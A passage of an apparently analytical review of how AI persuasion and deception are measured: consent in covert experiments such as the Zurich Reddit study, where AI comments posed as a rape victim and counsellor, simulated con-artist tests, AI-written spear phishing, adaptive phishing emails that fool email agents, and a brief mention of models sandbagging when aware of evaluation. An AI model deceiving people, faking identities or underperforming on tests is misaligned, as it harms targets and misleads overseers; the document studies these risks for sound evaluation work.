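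Some of the protections were weaker than they sound. The safeguards ruled out links, yet the AI's final request included a shortened link to the app. Participants could withdraw without penalty, but they had to complete all seven days to qualify for the honorarium.

Letting participants delete their data protects them but can make the results less accurate, because the people who feel most foolish may be the most likely to ask for deletion. If two of the ten people who installed the AI's app had asked for deletion, the AI's compliance rate would have fallen from 45% to 40%. Researchers should report how many people in each condition asked for deletion, even though they can no longer use those people's answers.

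### What participants agreed to

The main studies differ in whom they asked for consent and in what they concealed:

| Study | Who took part | What they did not know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* | Paid panel members | Whether their partner was a person or an AI, and when it was misleading them |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Paid panel members | Whether their partner was a person or an AI |
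| Akbulut and colleagues | Paid crowd workers | The AI's hidden goal, and that the funds, supplements and campaign groups were invented |
| Heiding and colleagues | University volunteers | That the emails imitated phishing and the links were tracked |
| Gressel and colleagues | University volunteers | That one partner was an AI and that the study was about scams |
| Czybik and colleagues | A university's staff | Which emails belonged to the announced exercise |

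Researchers can often be open about the AI and conceal only its aim. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants knew they would talk to an AI and that the researchers were withholding some details. Afterwards they learned of the AI's hidden incentive and rated how morally wrong it was. The consent form for *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) went further and warned that information in the study might be inaccurate. Such a warning is fair to participants but probably makes them more sceptical than a fraudster's victims, so the results may understate how well the AI would deceive unwarned people.

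Debriefing works best when researchers can give participants the correct facts. Everyone who had talked to a model promoting a conspiracy theory completed a corrective debriefing before leaving. After the quiz experiment, participants learned who had tried to persuade them and got the right answers, except to the forecasting questions, which had no answers yet. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video, written text and a compulsory quiz, which is more reliable than a page people can click past.

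When a study changes political opinions, researchers have no right answer to restore in the debriefing. In the policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an average shift of 1.9 points remained months later. That is small, but researchers who move thousands of people's views on assisted suicide or the monarchy can't assume that the effect ends with the session.

Czybik and colleagues relied on permission from the university whose staff received their phishing emails, and coordinated the test with its data protection office, security team and administration. Such a test reaches people who would never volunteer for a study, which makes the click-through rate more realistic. But an employer's permission protects staff less than their own consent would, because the employer also has an interest in finding out who clicks.

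### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers did not ask the moderators or the people they replied to for consent, and did not disclose that an AI had written the comments. For some replies, a second model had inferred the recipient's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

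*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed an archive of 1,532 of these comments from 33 accounts and found that the AI claimed an identity or personal experience in 43% of them. The moderators' public statement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The researchers informed the moderators on 17 March, after the experiment had ended. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the study was important enough to justify doing so and that disclosure would have made it unfeasible. They said they had checked every comment for harm. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), presents the work as a response to warnings that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion.

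The moderators replied that they would have refused permission. They filed a complaint with the university and asked it to apologise, review its approval of the study and advise against publication. They also objected that the ethics commission had authorised values-based arguments, and that the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. On 26 April the moderators told the forum about the study. The forum had 3.8 million users, according to Ho (2025).

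The university's ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with communities before future experiments. But the university described the risks as minimal and the insights as important, and considered it disproportionate to suppress publication. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* reports that the researchers had not followed the ethics committee's recommendations. The committee had advised them to comply with the forum's rules, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

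Reddit banned the accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands, as 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports. The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the dataset, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

The experiment does badly against the four conditions that Gressel and colleagues' board applied. The researchers had a reason not to disclose it, since disclosure probably would have changed how people responded. But the risk is hard to call minimal when an AI posing as a rape survivor may be talking to a real one, and nobody could screen or monitor people who didn't know they were in a study. Checking each comment for harmful content did not address this risk, because the false identity was itself a possible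 source of harm. The people affected learned the truth from a public post 40 days after the researchers told the moderators.

It is less clear whether an honest alternative existed. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That avoids experimenting on people without their consent, but it can't show whether a live reply changes someone's mind. A better alternative would have been to recruit forum members who agreed to receive some AI-written replies over several months without knowing which. They would have been warier than usual, but equally so in a comparison group receiving human-written replies.

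The harm may also extend beyond the people who received replies. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Cornell's Sara Gilbert asks whether people will still trust that they aren't talking to bots, and whether the forum can work if they don't. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, a statement for the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, also condemns the experiment as unethical.

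The covert design also didn't make the experiment a good test of AI against humans. An AI that can invent a relevant life story has an advantage over a forum member who uses only her own, so a higher success rate for the AI would partly reflect its permission to lie. Other researchers can't use the archive to find out whether personalisation helped, because it doesn't record which comments came from which condition.

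The moderators argued that publishing the results would encourage more intrusions of this kind, and that losing a publication is a reasonable deterrent. This is a good argument, because academics are rewarded mainly for publishing. But it doesn't rule out studying the comments. Reddit authorised the moderators to release them, which let Jaidka and Ahmed study how the AI had argued without experimenting on anyone.

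### What a substitute for loss leaves out

A fraud victim may have to take several steps before losing anything, and most experiments stop at an early one. In the simplest case,

share who lose money = share who take the harmless step × share of those who would then pay.

The experiments measure only the first factor. Ten people installed the app that Gressel and colleagues' AI recommended, and four installed the one the human recommended. If the human's four installers were more than 2.5 times as likely to pay, the human would have had more paying victims. This is possible, because a persuader who wins over more people probably wins over more half-hearted ones too. A substitute can also rank two persuaders correctly but be a poor measure of how much money either would take.

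Click-through rates overstate how many people would hand over something valuable, whether a human or an AI wrote the email. They also leave out any conversation after the click. A human might handle a suspicious victim's unexpected questions better, or an AI might answer them faster and more patiently, so it is unclear whose success click-through rates overstate more.

The request to try a harmless app was closer to fraud because it came from someone the participant had grown to trust, although that person asked as a member of the study team. Substituting this request for a real loss may have favoured the AI over real criminals, because it tests little of the skill needed in the final stage of a scam. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that this stage, which scam compounds leave to senior staff, takes improvisation and a careful reading of the victim's emotions. Gressel and colleagues accept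 that their compliance rates do not predict financial loss.

People may give away a bonus more readily than savings, which would inflate donations to both human and AI persuaders. The £1 maximum may also hide part of the better persuader's lead, because a target who has given the full amount can't give any more. We can't infer from either bias whether the same lead would hold for £1,000.

An invented charity or campaign group could make donations harder to win, because the persuader can't rely on an established name such as Save the Children. But the target also can't find bad reviews or discover that the organisation doesn't exist. Akbulut and colleagues forbade participants to leave the browser window so that they couldn't look up the invented groups. The ban removes one of the best defences against fraud and probably inflates any persuader's success rate. It may help an AI most, because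 models tend to make many more factual claims than humans do, and a suspicious target could otherwise check each one.

Deception about money can also become less effective with repetition. Panel members who learn in a debriefing that a charity was invented may doubt the next charity they see, and people who think a donation is pretend have little reason to refuse. Researchers could reduce this problem by using real charities wherever the experiment doesn't require false ones.

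Researchers could also get closer to real loss without causing it. Participants might earn £20 in an unrelated task, then meet a human or AI persuader a week later who asks for £1, £5 or the full £20, with the amount chosen at random. The researchers would return the money at the debriefing. If the AI's lead over humans shrank as the stakes rose, researchers should not assume that it carries over to someone's savings. If the lead held steady, experiments with smaller stakes would become more credible, although £20 is still far less than a pension.

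### Whether to publish the materials

Publication lets other researchers find mistakes and repeat an experiment with a new model or a better human baseline. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the preprint of the *Science* study of 19 models, came with all its code and replication materials. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* has public code and data too. The political arguments and invented investment funds in such studies would be of little use to a criminal.

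Gressel and colleagues built a working agent that befriends strangers. They withheld its code and instructions, the interview transcripts and the scammers' guide, citing participants' privacy and the risk of misuse. Verified researchers can request the code, subject to ethical review. In August 2025 the team reported its findings to Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google so that the companies could improve their safeguards.

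One objection to withholding the code is that it may do little to stop organised criminals, who already use commercial models and employ their own AI specialists. Secrecy could still deter smaller groups that lack the skill to build such a system, and outside researchers with a good reason can ask for access.

For ethical reasons, Gressel and colleagues could not send real scam conversations to outside companies' content filters, so they tested the filters on artificial ones. They published these artificial conversations and the code that generated them. Other teams can now test new filters on the same material, though criminals could presumably learn from it too.

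Researchers should decide item by item what to publish. Anonymous counts of the participants who complied with each partner, for example, would not help a scammer. Researchers who withhold a dangerous tool can still publish the outcomes, the participants' instructions and the debriefing, which are what readers need to judge the experiment.

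## Simulated targets, AI judges and rating panels

Researchers can avoid deceiving or upsetting participants by having a second AI model play the target, or by having an AI judge read a transcript and decide whether the persuader tried to manipulate anyone. They can also ask a panel of people to rate messages written for someone else, though these raters have no stake in the outcome.

Simulated targets, AI judges and rating panels can show what a model writes and how readily it manipulates. They are much weaker evidence of how many people would give in, because no human target's beliefs or behaviour change.

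### Why developers use them

Simulated targets are attractive mainly because they are cheaper and faster than human participants. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* paid participants $2.50 for each typed conversation, which took about nine minutes. At that rate, 10,000 conversations would cost $25,000 in payments alone, and a developer would have to pay that again for every new version of a model. Akbulut and colleagues also used simulated conversations because they could instruct the model to act more adversarially than they would have allowed with real participants.

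*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), a thesis that used simulated targets throughout, argues that models are valid substitutes for human targets because they learned from so much human writing. This argument is weak because a model may reproduce how people talk when they are persuaded without reproducing how often they are persuaded. Similarly, a novelist can write a convincing scam victim without being likely to fall for the scam herself.

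The experimenter also partly decides how persuadable a simulated target is. Akbulut and colleagues gave their targets low or high expertise and low or high resistance. Suppose low-resistance targets comply 50% of the time and high-resistance targets 10%. An even mix gives a compliance rate of 30%, but if only one target in five is low-resistance, the rate is 18%. The simulation can't show which mix is closer to the public. Akbulut and colleagues avoided this problem by using the simulated conversations only to count manipulative tactics.

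### A con artist, a mark and $100

In MakeMePay, a test developed by OpenAI, one model plays a con artist and another plays a "mark" with $100. In *Make Me Pay*, a version for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, the con artist's task is to persuade the mark to donate some or all of the money. The money is imaginary, and the model playing the mark has no use for money.

Schmalbach, in *GPT-4.5*, reports that GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57% of conversations and GPT-4o in 1%. The test can't support Schmalbach's suggestion that GPT-4.5 may be the most effective digital con artist yet. GPT-4o has changed real people's beliefs about conspiracy theories, so its 1% doesn't mean it is unpersuasive. It may have refused to play a con artist or made only weak attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reports no significant increase in safety risk over existing models, so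 the company apparently did not treat the 57% as a sign of much greater danger to people.

According to Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models?*, OpenAI described MakeMePay more narrowly when it released its o1 models, saying the test measures manipulation "in the context of one model persuading the other to make a payment".

The ranking of models in the simulation can depend on how researchers score it. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) ran MakeMePay 100 times for each pair of models and scored the average donation instead of the share of marks who paid. A con artist who gets $1 from every mark ranks above one who gets $100 from every tenth mark by success rate (100% against 10%), but below by average donation ($1 against $10).

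In a related test, MakeMeSay, one model tries to get a second model, which simulates a person, to say a secret codeword without the second model guessing what the word is. Inspect lists OpenAI's result for GPT-4o as 30%, based on 1,600 games. If the games were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 28% to 32%. This is a precise estimate of how often GPT-4o tricks one particular model, but running more games would not make it a better estimate of how often it tricks people.

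OpenDeception also tests deception through simulations with several AI agents. Akbulut and colleagues warn that the quality of such tests depends on how realistic their simulated users are.

People can also play the target. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) gave participants an imaginary $100 and up to ten rounds of conversation with an AI that tried to get it from them. The researchers told participants they would lose no real money but should respond as they would in real life. The experiment therefore measures what people do with pretend money, and even a real £1 bonus is probably a better test.

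### Do simulated targets behave like people?

Akbulut and colleagues had an AI judge count manipulative tactics in both real and simulated conversations about public policy:

| Share of replies with a manipulative tactic | Real targets | Simulated targets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini told to use the tactics | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Gemini given only a hidden goal | 8.8% | 22.3% |

The simulation more than doubled both rates, but the ratio between them was similar (3.4 with real targets and 2.9 with simulated ones). Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and disparagement of other groups were the most common tactics with both kinds of target. A developer could therefore have learned from the simulation that the instruction greatly increased manipulation, but not how often users would encounter it.

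Akbulut and colleagues think the rates were probably higher because real and simulated participants interact differently. A target instructed to resist, for example, may give the persuader more chances to apply pressure. But the researchers were also free to make Gemini more adversarial in the simulations. If they did, the difference between the columns reflects Gemini's instructions as well as the change of targets.

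Simulated targets can also be too consistent. In an experiment in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), either a person or OpenAI's o3 tried to persuade a human target to choose a particular policy. The researchers assigned each target a set of preferences and paid a bonus for choosing the policy that best fitted those preferences. They excluded 182 of the 366 completed trials because the target did not initially choose that policy. A program that followed the assigned preferences would not have made this mistake. Real targets are often confused about what they want, and this confusion may be why a persuader succeeds or fails.

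A simulation can get the average change in belief right and still misjudge how many people a persuader wins over. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) cites work by Bisbee and colleagues (2024) in which simulated answers varied less than those of a real population. Suppose beliefs move by 10 points on average among both real and simulated targets, with a standard deviation of 25 points for the real targets and 5 for the simulated ones. If someone has to move at least 20 points before acting, and the changes are normally distributed, about 34% of real targets would act but only 2% of simulated ones.

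Real people also drop out, as 10 of the 32 who enrolled in the week of texting with Gressel and colleagues' AI did. A simulated target normally keeps replying for as long as the software runs, so a simulation penalizes a boring or pushy persuader too little. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites *Simulated customers never walk away*, a comparison with real purchases, and another study that calls simulated users "unreliable proxies for human users" in tests of AI agents. Judging by their titles, neither cited study is about persuasion experiments, but a tendency to stay and cooperate would matter at least as much there.

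### How to check a simulation

Comparing each simulated target with its real counterpart is useful because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses discussions from r/ChangeMyView, where people mark the replies that changed their minds. The researchers show a model the same arguments and compare its judgement with the person's. They also vary whether the model responds in the first person or as an observer, since a model might predict someone else's reaction better than it acts one out. The comparison is limited because forum members have asked for counterarguments and each judgement covers only one reply.

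*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* compared people with three kinds of simulated target over several turns. In one part of the study, the researchers started the simulated targets from related beliefs that real participants had reported. This keeps differences in starting views from being mistaken for differences in persuadability. However, the standard text condition had only 32 human conversations. If belief change has a standard deviation of 25 points, the average from 32 conversations is uncertain by about 9 points either way, so a simulation could be quite inaccurate and still appear to match the human results.

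Checks on whether simulated targets behave like real people should not depend entirely on AI. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, models simulated the users and labelled the reactions, and Claude ran further checks on the text without human coding. If models play reluctant people badly and also misread reluctance when judging it, such a comparison could miss the problem.

Developers often want to know only whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one. A simulation with the wrong average could still show this if it ranked models correctly. The comparison by Akbulut and colleagues is mildly encouraging, but it involved only two sets of instructions for one model. A random ordering of two conditions would be right half the time, compared with once in 120 for five models. Hackenburg and colleagues have already tested six AI models on real people. Another team could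 run the same six against simulated targets and compare the order, although the result would mean little for models whose real effects are nearly equal.

### AI judges

Akbulut and colleagues' AI judge often disagreed with lay raters on difficult cases, but mistakes by the lay raters may partly explain this. On a small number of these cases, the researchers measured how well the judge and the lay raters each agreed with experts, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the AI judge, and −0.046 between the experts and the lay raters.

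Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge understood manipulation more consistently than lay people did. That may be true, but 0.15 is still very low. Perhaps nobody has a dependable standard for borderline cases, in which case a better judge would not solve the problem.

In simulated conversations where Gemini only helped the target decide, the judge found tactics in 1.9% of replies, so it can't have wrongly flagged many ordinary helpful replies. It may make this mistake more often with forceful but honest arguments.

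Judging whether a message is persuasive is harder than spotting a tactic, because persuasiveness depends on the reader. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026), five older models, including GPT-4, wrote 17,916 emails using details from public Instagram accounts. The researchers sent none of them. Instead, a panel of three AI judges checked each email for eight qualities, such as a credible sender, and decided by majority. Depending on the model, the panel rated 78–99.7% of the emails persuasive, compared with 33% of 3,937 real spear-phishing emails.

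The AI panel agreed with two human annotators on 97.75% of 1,200 labels. High agreement was easy to reach because the AI-written emails had nearly all the qualities being judged. If the emails in the check were typical, a judge that always answered yes would have been right about 90% of the time. The human annotators only read the emails, so their agreement with the judges can't show that the emails rated persuasive would make anyone act.

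The labels also cannot separate the four strongest models, because all four scored above 96% on persuasiveness. Click-through rates for personalised AI emails have ranged from about 10% to 54% in experiments with real recipients.

### People who rate other people's emails

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues also showed emails to 70 people recruited through Prolific, who rated how suspicious each one was from 1 to 5. Each person saw three phishing emails, either AI-written or real, and two harmless emails from the archives of the energy company Enron.

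| Group | Suspicion of phishing emails | Suspicion of harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| Saw AI-written phishing | 2.75 | 3.11 |
| Saw real phishing | 4.44 | 2.83 |

The 1.69-point gap between the two kinds of phishing is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.000001). On average, people even found the AI's phishing less suspicious than harmless office mail.

But the comparison favoured the AI. The real phishing came from a database of emails that people or organisations had reported, so an email that fooled all its recipients would probably never have entered it. The AI's emails were also far more personalised, with the AI judges finding personalisation in 75–92% of each model's emails and 9% of the real ones. The researchers acknowledge that AI may have written some of the real emails too. The study therefore shows that fresh, personalised emails look less suspicious than phishing that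 has already been reported, but not that AI writes better phishing emails than a human expert.

The ratings also measure how people judged the emails, not how they would act on them. The raters saw screenshots with the links removed, and the personal details in the AI's emails belonged to strangers. The raters therefore couldn't tell whether those details were true, or react as they would to a message about their own lives. Being asked about suspicion probably also made them warier than they would be of their own email, which may be why they rated harmless emails about 3 out of 5 for suspicion.

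Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues say that the ratings measure how plausible the emails seem, not whether an attack would succeed. They considered it unethical to test the emails on the people whose details the emails contained. Other researchers have measured clicks with harmless links, so a rating panel is not the only ethical option. Rating panels may be most useful for choosing which emails to test on real recipients.

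### When the target really is an AI

More people now let AI agents read and answer their email, which gives phishers a new kind of target. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested how such agents handle malicious requests. No people took part, and the researchers wanted to measure the agents' own behaviour rather than use them as stand-ins for people.

Six agents safely handled every phishing email drawn from older public collections. The researchers then had an AI system adapt its emails using feedback on how agents responded, and the adapted emails fooled four of the six much more often. In a test on nine other agents, four detected fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45% of the malicious requests. Passing a test on old phishing emails is therefore poor evidence that an agent is safe from an attacker who adapts.

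Tan and colleagues count an email as detected if the agent reports, archives, ignores or unsubscribes from it. An agent could do any of these without recognising the danger, so "safely handled" describes the measure better than "detected". The researchers scored the agents' chosen actions and draft replies but did not carry out the actions or send the replies. Many comparisons also use very few emails. Some rates are multiples of one twelfth, which suggests about 12 phishing emails per comparison. If an agent safely handles 8 of 12, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 39% to 86%.

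These results don't measure how people would respond to the same emails, and models can be much harder to fool than people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged every AI-written email in Heiding and colleagues' experiment, although more than half of the recipients had clicked. The comparison is uneven because nobody had asked the recipients to look for anything suspicious, but a simulated recipient based on that model might have made the emails look ineffective.

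AgentPhishing also shows how much the choice of target model can matter. Tan and colleagues combined missed phishing, compliance and misclassified emails into a susceptibility score from 0 to 1. Across emails adapted to six agents, Kimi K2.5 averaged 0.43 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.04. Someone choosing an email agent would want to know about this difference, but in a test like MakeMePay it would be a source of error, because two simulated targets that differ so widely can't both respond as people do.

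### Correcting a large simulation with a small human sample

Researchers can measure how wrong a simulation is on a few real people, then adjust the result for everyone else:

corrected estimate = simulated mean + (real mean − simulated mean for the same people).

Suppose that 40% of 10,000 simulated targets comply with an AI's request. The researchers also test the AI on 200 real people, of whom 30% comply, and on a simulated version of each of the 200, of which 42% comply. The simulation is 12 percentage points too high for these people, so the corrected estimate is

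40 + (30 − 42) = 28%.

The same sum can be written as 30 + (40 − 42). The 30% comes from the real people, and the simulation lowers it by only 2 points because the simulated results suggest that the 200 were slightly easier to persuade than the population as a whole. The 10,000 simulated conversations therefore contribute much less than their number implies.

How much they help depends on how often the simulation is right about individuals. If D is the share of the 200 for whom it predicts the wrong outcome, the 95% interval extends

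1.96 × √[0.24/10,000 + (D − 0.12²)/200]

either way. The first term under the root comes from the simulated targets and is tiny. The second comes from the real people.

| Simulation is wrong about | Corrected estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12% of people (the minimum possible here) | 28% | ±4.6 points |
| 22% of people | 28% | ±6.4 points |
| 47% of people (predictions unrelated to outcomes) | 28% | ±9.4 points |

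The real sample alone would give 30%, plus or minus 6.4 points, so the correction makes the estimate more precise only if the simulation is right about more than about 78% of individuals. That is a demanding standard, since predicting that nobody would comply would be right for about 70% of them. Even in the best case, the simulation adds only as much precision as about 180 extra participants would. Running a million simulated conversations instead of 10,000 would hardly increase that gain.

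Researchers can limit the effect of a poor simulation by multiplying the 2-point adjustment by a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 ignores the simulation, and a weight of 0.5 gives 29%. Prediction-powered inference includes methods for choosing the weight from the data.

### What the correction assumes

The 200 real people should be a random sample of the population that the 10,000 simulated targets represent. If the 200 are university volunteers and the simulation covers the whole country, the 12-point error may not apply to pensioners. The simulated targets also need to be based on facts about particular people, such as age and starting opinion, because thousands of runs of one generic character would not represent any of them.

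Real and simulated targets must face the same persuader and the same request, and success must be measured the same way for both. The researchers should finalise the simulation before they see how the 200 real targets responded. If they adjust it until it fits those people, the measured error will be smaller than the error for everyone else.

A correction that works on average can still be wrong for particular groups. If a simulation overestimates compliance by 20 points for younger people and 4 points for older people, and the two groups are the same size, its average error is 12 points. Subtracting 12 from both estimates would leave the figure for younger people 8 points too high and the figure for older people 8 points too low. Protecting a vulnerable group therefore requires real participants from that group.

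### Why each new model needs its own correction

The 12-point error applies to one simulated target and one persuader, and it may be different for another persuader. Suppose 50% of simulated targets comply with the developer's next model. Subtracting 12 points would give 38%, which looks like a large increase from the old model's 28%. But if the new model succeeds partly through arguments that persuade other models and not people, the simulation might overestimate compliance by 25 points. The true figure would then be 25%, slightly lower than the old model's.

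Using simulated targets to train the persuader or choose its instructions carries a serious risk, because the process rewards anything that works on the simulation. In AgentPhishing, adapting the emails to one agent, Qwen3.7-Plus, raised that agent's susceptibility score from 0.12 to 0.95. A persuader trained against simulated people could similarly learn the simulation's weaknesses, and its score would rise whether or not it became better at persuading humans. Changing the model that plays the target also calls for a new correction.

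Repeating the correction with 200 participants would cost only $500 at $2.50 per conversation, not counting platform fees. But that sample is too small to detect small changes. If the corrected estimate for each of two models is uncertain by 6.4 points, the difference between them is uncertain by about 9 points.

A comparison with human experts needs more real participants. Canvassers can't hold 10,000 conversations with simulated targets, and the results would need a separate correction for the canvassers anyway. It is simpler to randomly assign real people to the model or a canvasser, after using simulations to choose which models and instructions to include.

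## From human baselines to benchmarks and safety thresholds

A comparison on real people applies only to the model tested, and developers release new models every few months. Hiring experts again for each one would be expensive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment, the canvassers had 1,020 conversations. If each took ten minutes, the median for that experiment, their talking time alone cost about £24,000 at £140 an hour.

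Researchers can spread that cost by turning the experiment into a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing models. They store the experts' results and, for each new model, recruit participants only for that model and a control group.

### Keeping the test the same

Every round needs the same task, request, time limit, scoring, and rules for recruiting and paying participants. It also needs new participants, because previous ones have been debriefed and know what the researchers are looking for.

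Researchers eventually have to replace topics. Opinions about a peace deal in Ukraine, for example, may harden within a year, or the question may stop making sense. Researchers can use the old and new topics side by side for one round to measure how much harder the new one is, and then drop the old one.

The model's instructions should also improve over time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company tests for severe risks, treats the result of any single test as a lower bound on a model's ability, because prompts and supporting software keep getting better. A higher score in a later round may therefore come from better instructions rather than a better model. Evaluators can separate the two effects by running the previous model with the new instructions.

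Researchers should also choose the comparison model in advance. The blogger thezvi complains in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that Google compared its new model with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some safety measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that the new model always came out ahead.

### A stored score that misleads

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2026 human experts persuaded 30% of their targets to install a harmless app. A control group saw the same request without any conversation, and 10% installed it. Two years later, researchers test a new model on new participants:

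| Share who installed the app | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10% | 20% |
| Human experts | 30% | not tested |
| New model | not tested | 36% |

The model seems to beat the stored score of 30% by 6 percentage points. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that lead is about 2 to 10 points, so the difference even looks statistically significant.

But the 2028 participants were easier to persuade, since twice as many of them installed the app without talking to anyone. The experts' effect was 30 − 10 = 20 points and the model's was 36 − 20 = 16, so the model is 4 points behind. The same correction gives the score that the experts would probably have achieved with the new participants:

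linked human score = stored human score + (new control − old control) = 30 + (20 − 10) = 40%.

The correction makes the comparison less precise because it uses four groups instead of two. The 95% interval extends

1.96 × √[(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.36 × 0.64 + 0.20 × 0.80)/1,000] ≈ 5.2 points

either way. The model's true position could therefore be anywhere from about 9 points behind the experts to 1 point ahead. If the researchers had hired experts again and 40% of targets had complied, the interval would have extended 4.3 points. A larger control group is a cheap way to recover some of that precision, because nobody has to talk to its members.

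### What the control can't correct

The calculation assumes that an easier group of participants raises every success rate by the same number of percentage points. Other assumptions are just as reasonable, and they give quite different answers:

| What stays constant between rounds | Experts' expected rate in 2028 | Model's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from control | 40% | 4 points |
| Odds ratio to control | 49% | 13 points |
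| Ratio of rates to control | 60% | 24 points |

The model trails under all three assumptions, but the size of the gap depends more on which assumption is used than on sampling error. Data from the control group can't show which assumption is right, because its members didn't interact with a persuader.

One solution is to include an unchanged persuader in every round as well. Suppose an older model persuaded 22% of targets in 2026. In 2028, it should persuade 32% if the difference stays constant, 39% if the odds ratio does, and 44% if the ratio of rates does. Researchers could then link the human score using whichever assumption best predicts the old model's actual result. They need a model whose files they can keep, because companies withdraw commercial models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

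Human baselines can also become outdated without any change in the control group's results. People used to chatbots may start to distrust any stranger who writes fluently, so the experts of 2026 would do worse in 2028 even if the control rate stayed the same. Retesting an unchanged AI persuader would reveal only part of this decline. It seems sensible to hire a small group of experts again every two years or so, and whenever the medium changes. King writes that Google DeepMind plans to study audio, video and images, for which a baseline from typed conversations would be of little use.

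Later models may have learned from the study materials that Google DeepMind has published, which is a reason to keep some topics private. A model may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which OpenAI calls "sandbagging". According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon shows much more awareness that it is being evaluated than its predecessors did. OpenAI proposes either finding ways to draw out the model's real ability or assuming a cautiously high estimate of it.

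### Difference, percentile or ratio

Subtracting the experts' result from the model's gives the model's lead in the units of the outcome, such as percentage points or pence. This difference is still useful after models pass the best humans, because a lead of 20 points means more people persuaded than a lead of 10. Decision makers can use it to see how much a charity or a criminal would gain by replacing skilled people with the model for the same number of conversations. However, if experts persuade 85% of targets, no model can lead by more than 15 points.

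A percentile gives the model's rank among people. OpenAI used percentiles in its ChangeMyView test, which drew on downloaded discussions from the Reddit forum of that name. Testers rated the persuasiveness of replies by forum members and by models. In early 2025 OpenAI placed GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini between the 80th and 90th percentiles, meaning that testers would rate a random reply from one of these models as more persuasive than a random human reply 80–90% of the time.

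This percentile ranks the model's replies against individual human replies, so a forum member who always writes excellent replies might still comfortably beat the model. The humans were also volunteers rather than professional persuaders. Like other ratings by onlookers, the score doesn't measure how many people the model would persuade.

Percentiles become almost useless once models pass the best humans. If ratings are normally distributed with the same spread for both groups, the percentile is

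Φ(d/√2),

where d is the model's average lead in standard deviations and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. A lead of 1.5 standard deviations puts the model at the 86th percentile, and a lead of 3 puts it at the 98th. Doubling the lead again, to 6, adds less than two percentile points. A regulator who looked only at percentiles would see progress appear to stop.

A ratio to the control group can be measured without human experts and isn't capped at human performance, but it can be hard to interpret without the control group's rate. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change relative to people who had no conversation with an AI. This could mean a rise from 5% to 16%, or from 50% to 78%. The maximum across several measures is also likely to be partly due to luck.

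Developers could avoid most of these problems by publishing the success rate and number of participants for every group. Readers could then calculate the difference and the ratio, and link the results to another round.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

A benchmark score matters most when it triggers safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation in September. The company defines these thresholds as levels of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

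According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" through its interactions with people, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". The company calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

A human baseline could help with part of this definition. The definition doesn't quantify "substantially", and a developer could reasonably decide that an effect as large as a professional persuader's is substantial. Repeating the comparison across subjects and countries would give evidence about whether the effect occurs "systematically". But no experiment on willing participants can show harm at severe scale. Assessing that requires estimating how many people would misuse the model, how many targets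 they would reach and what each victim would lose.

Google DeepMind measures additional harm against a world without generative AI, where fraudsters can already hire people. A skilled human persuader is therefore a better comparison than a set of information cards. However, a model that loses to experts could still cross the threshold, because people who can't afford experts could use it to cause a great deal of additional harm.

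In practice, Google DeepMind relies on a lower "alert threshold", which should warn it before a model reaches the critical level. It assumes that if a model stays below the alert threshold, models developed before the next scheduled test won't reach the critical level. That assumption is riskier if the test could miss a large improvement.

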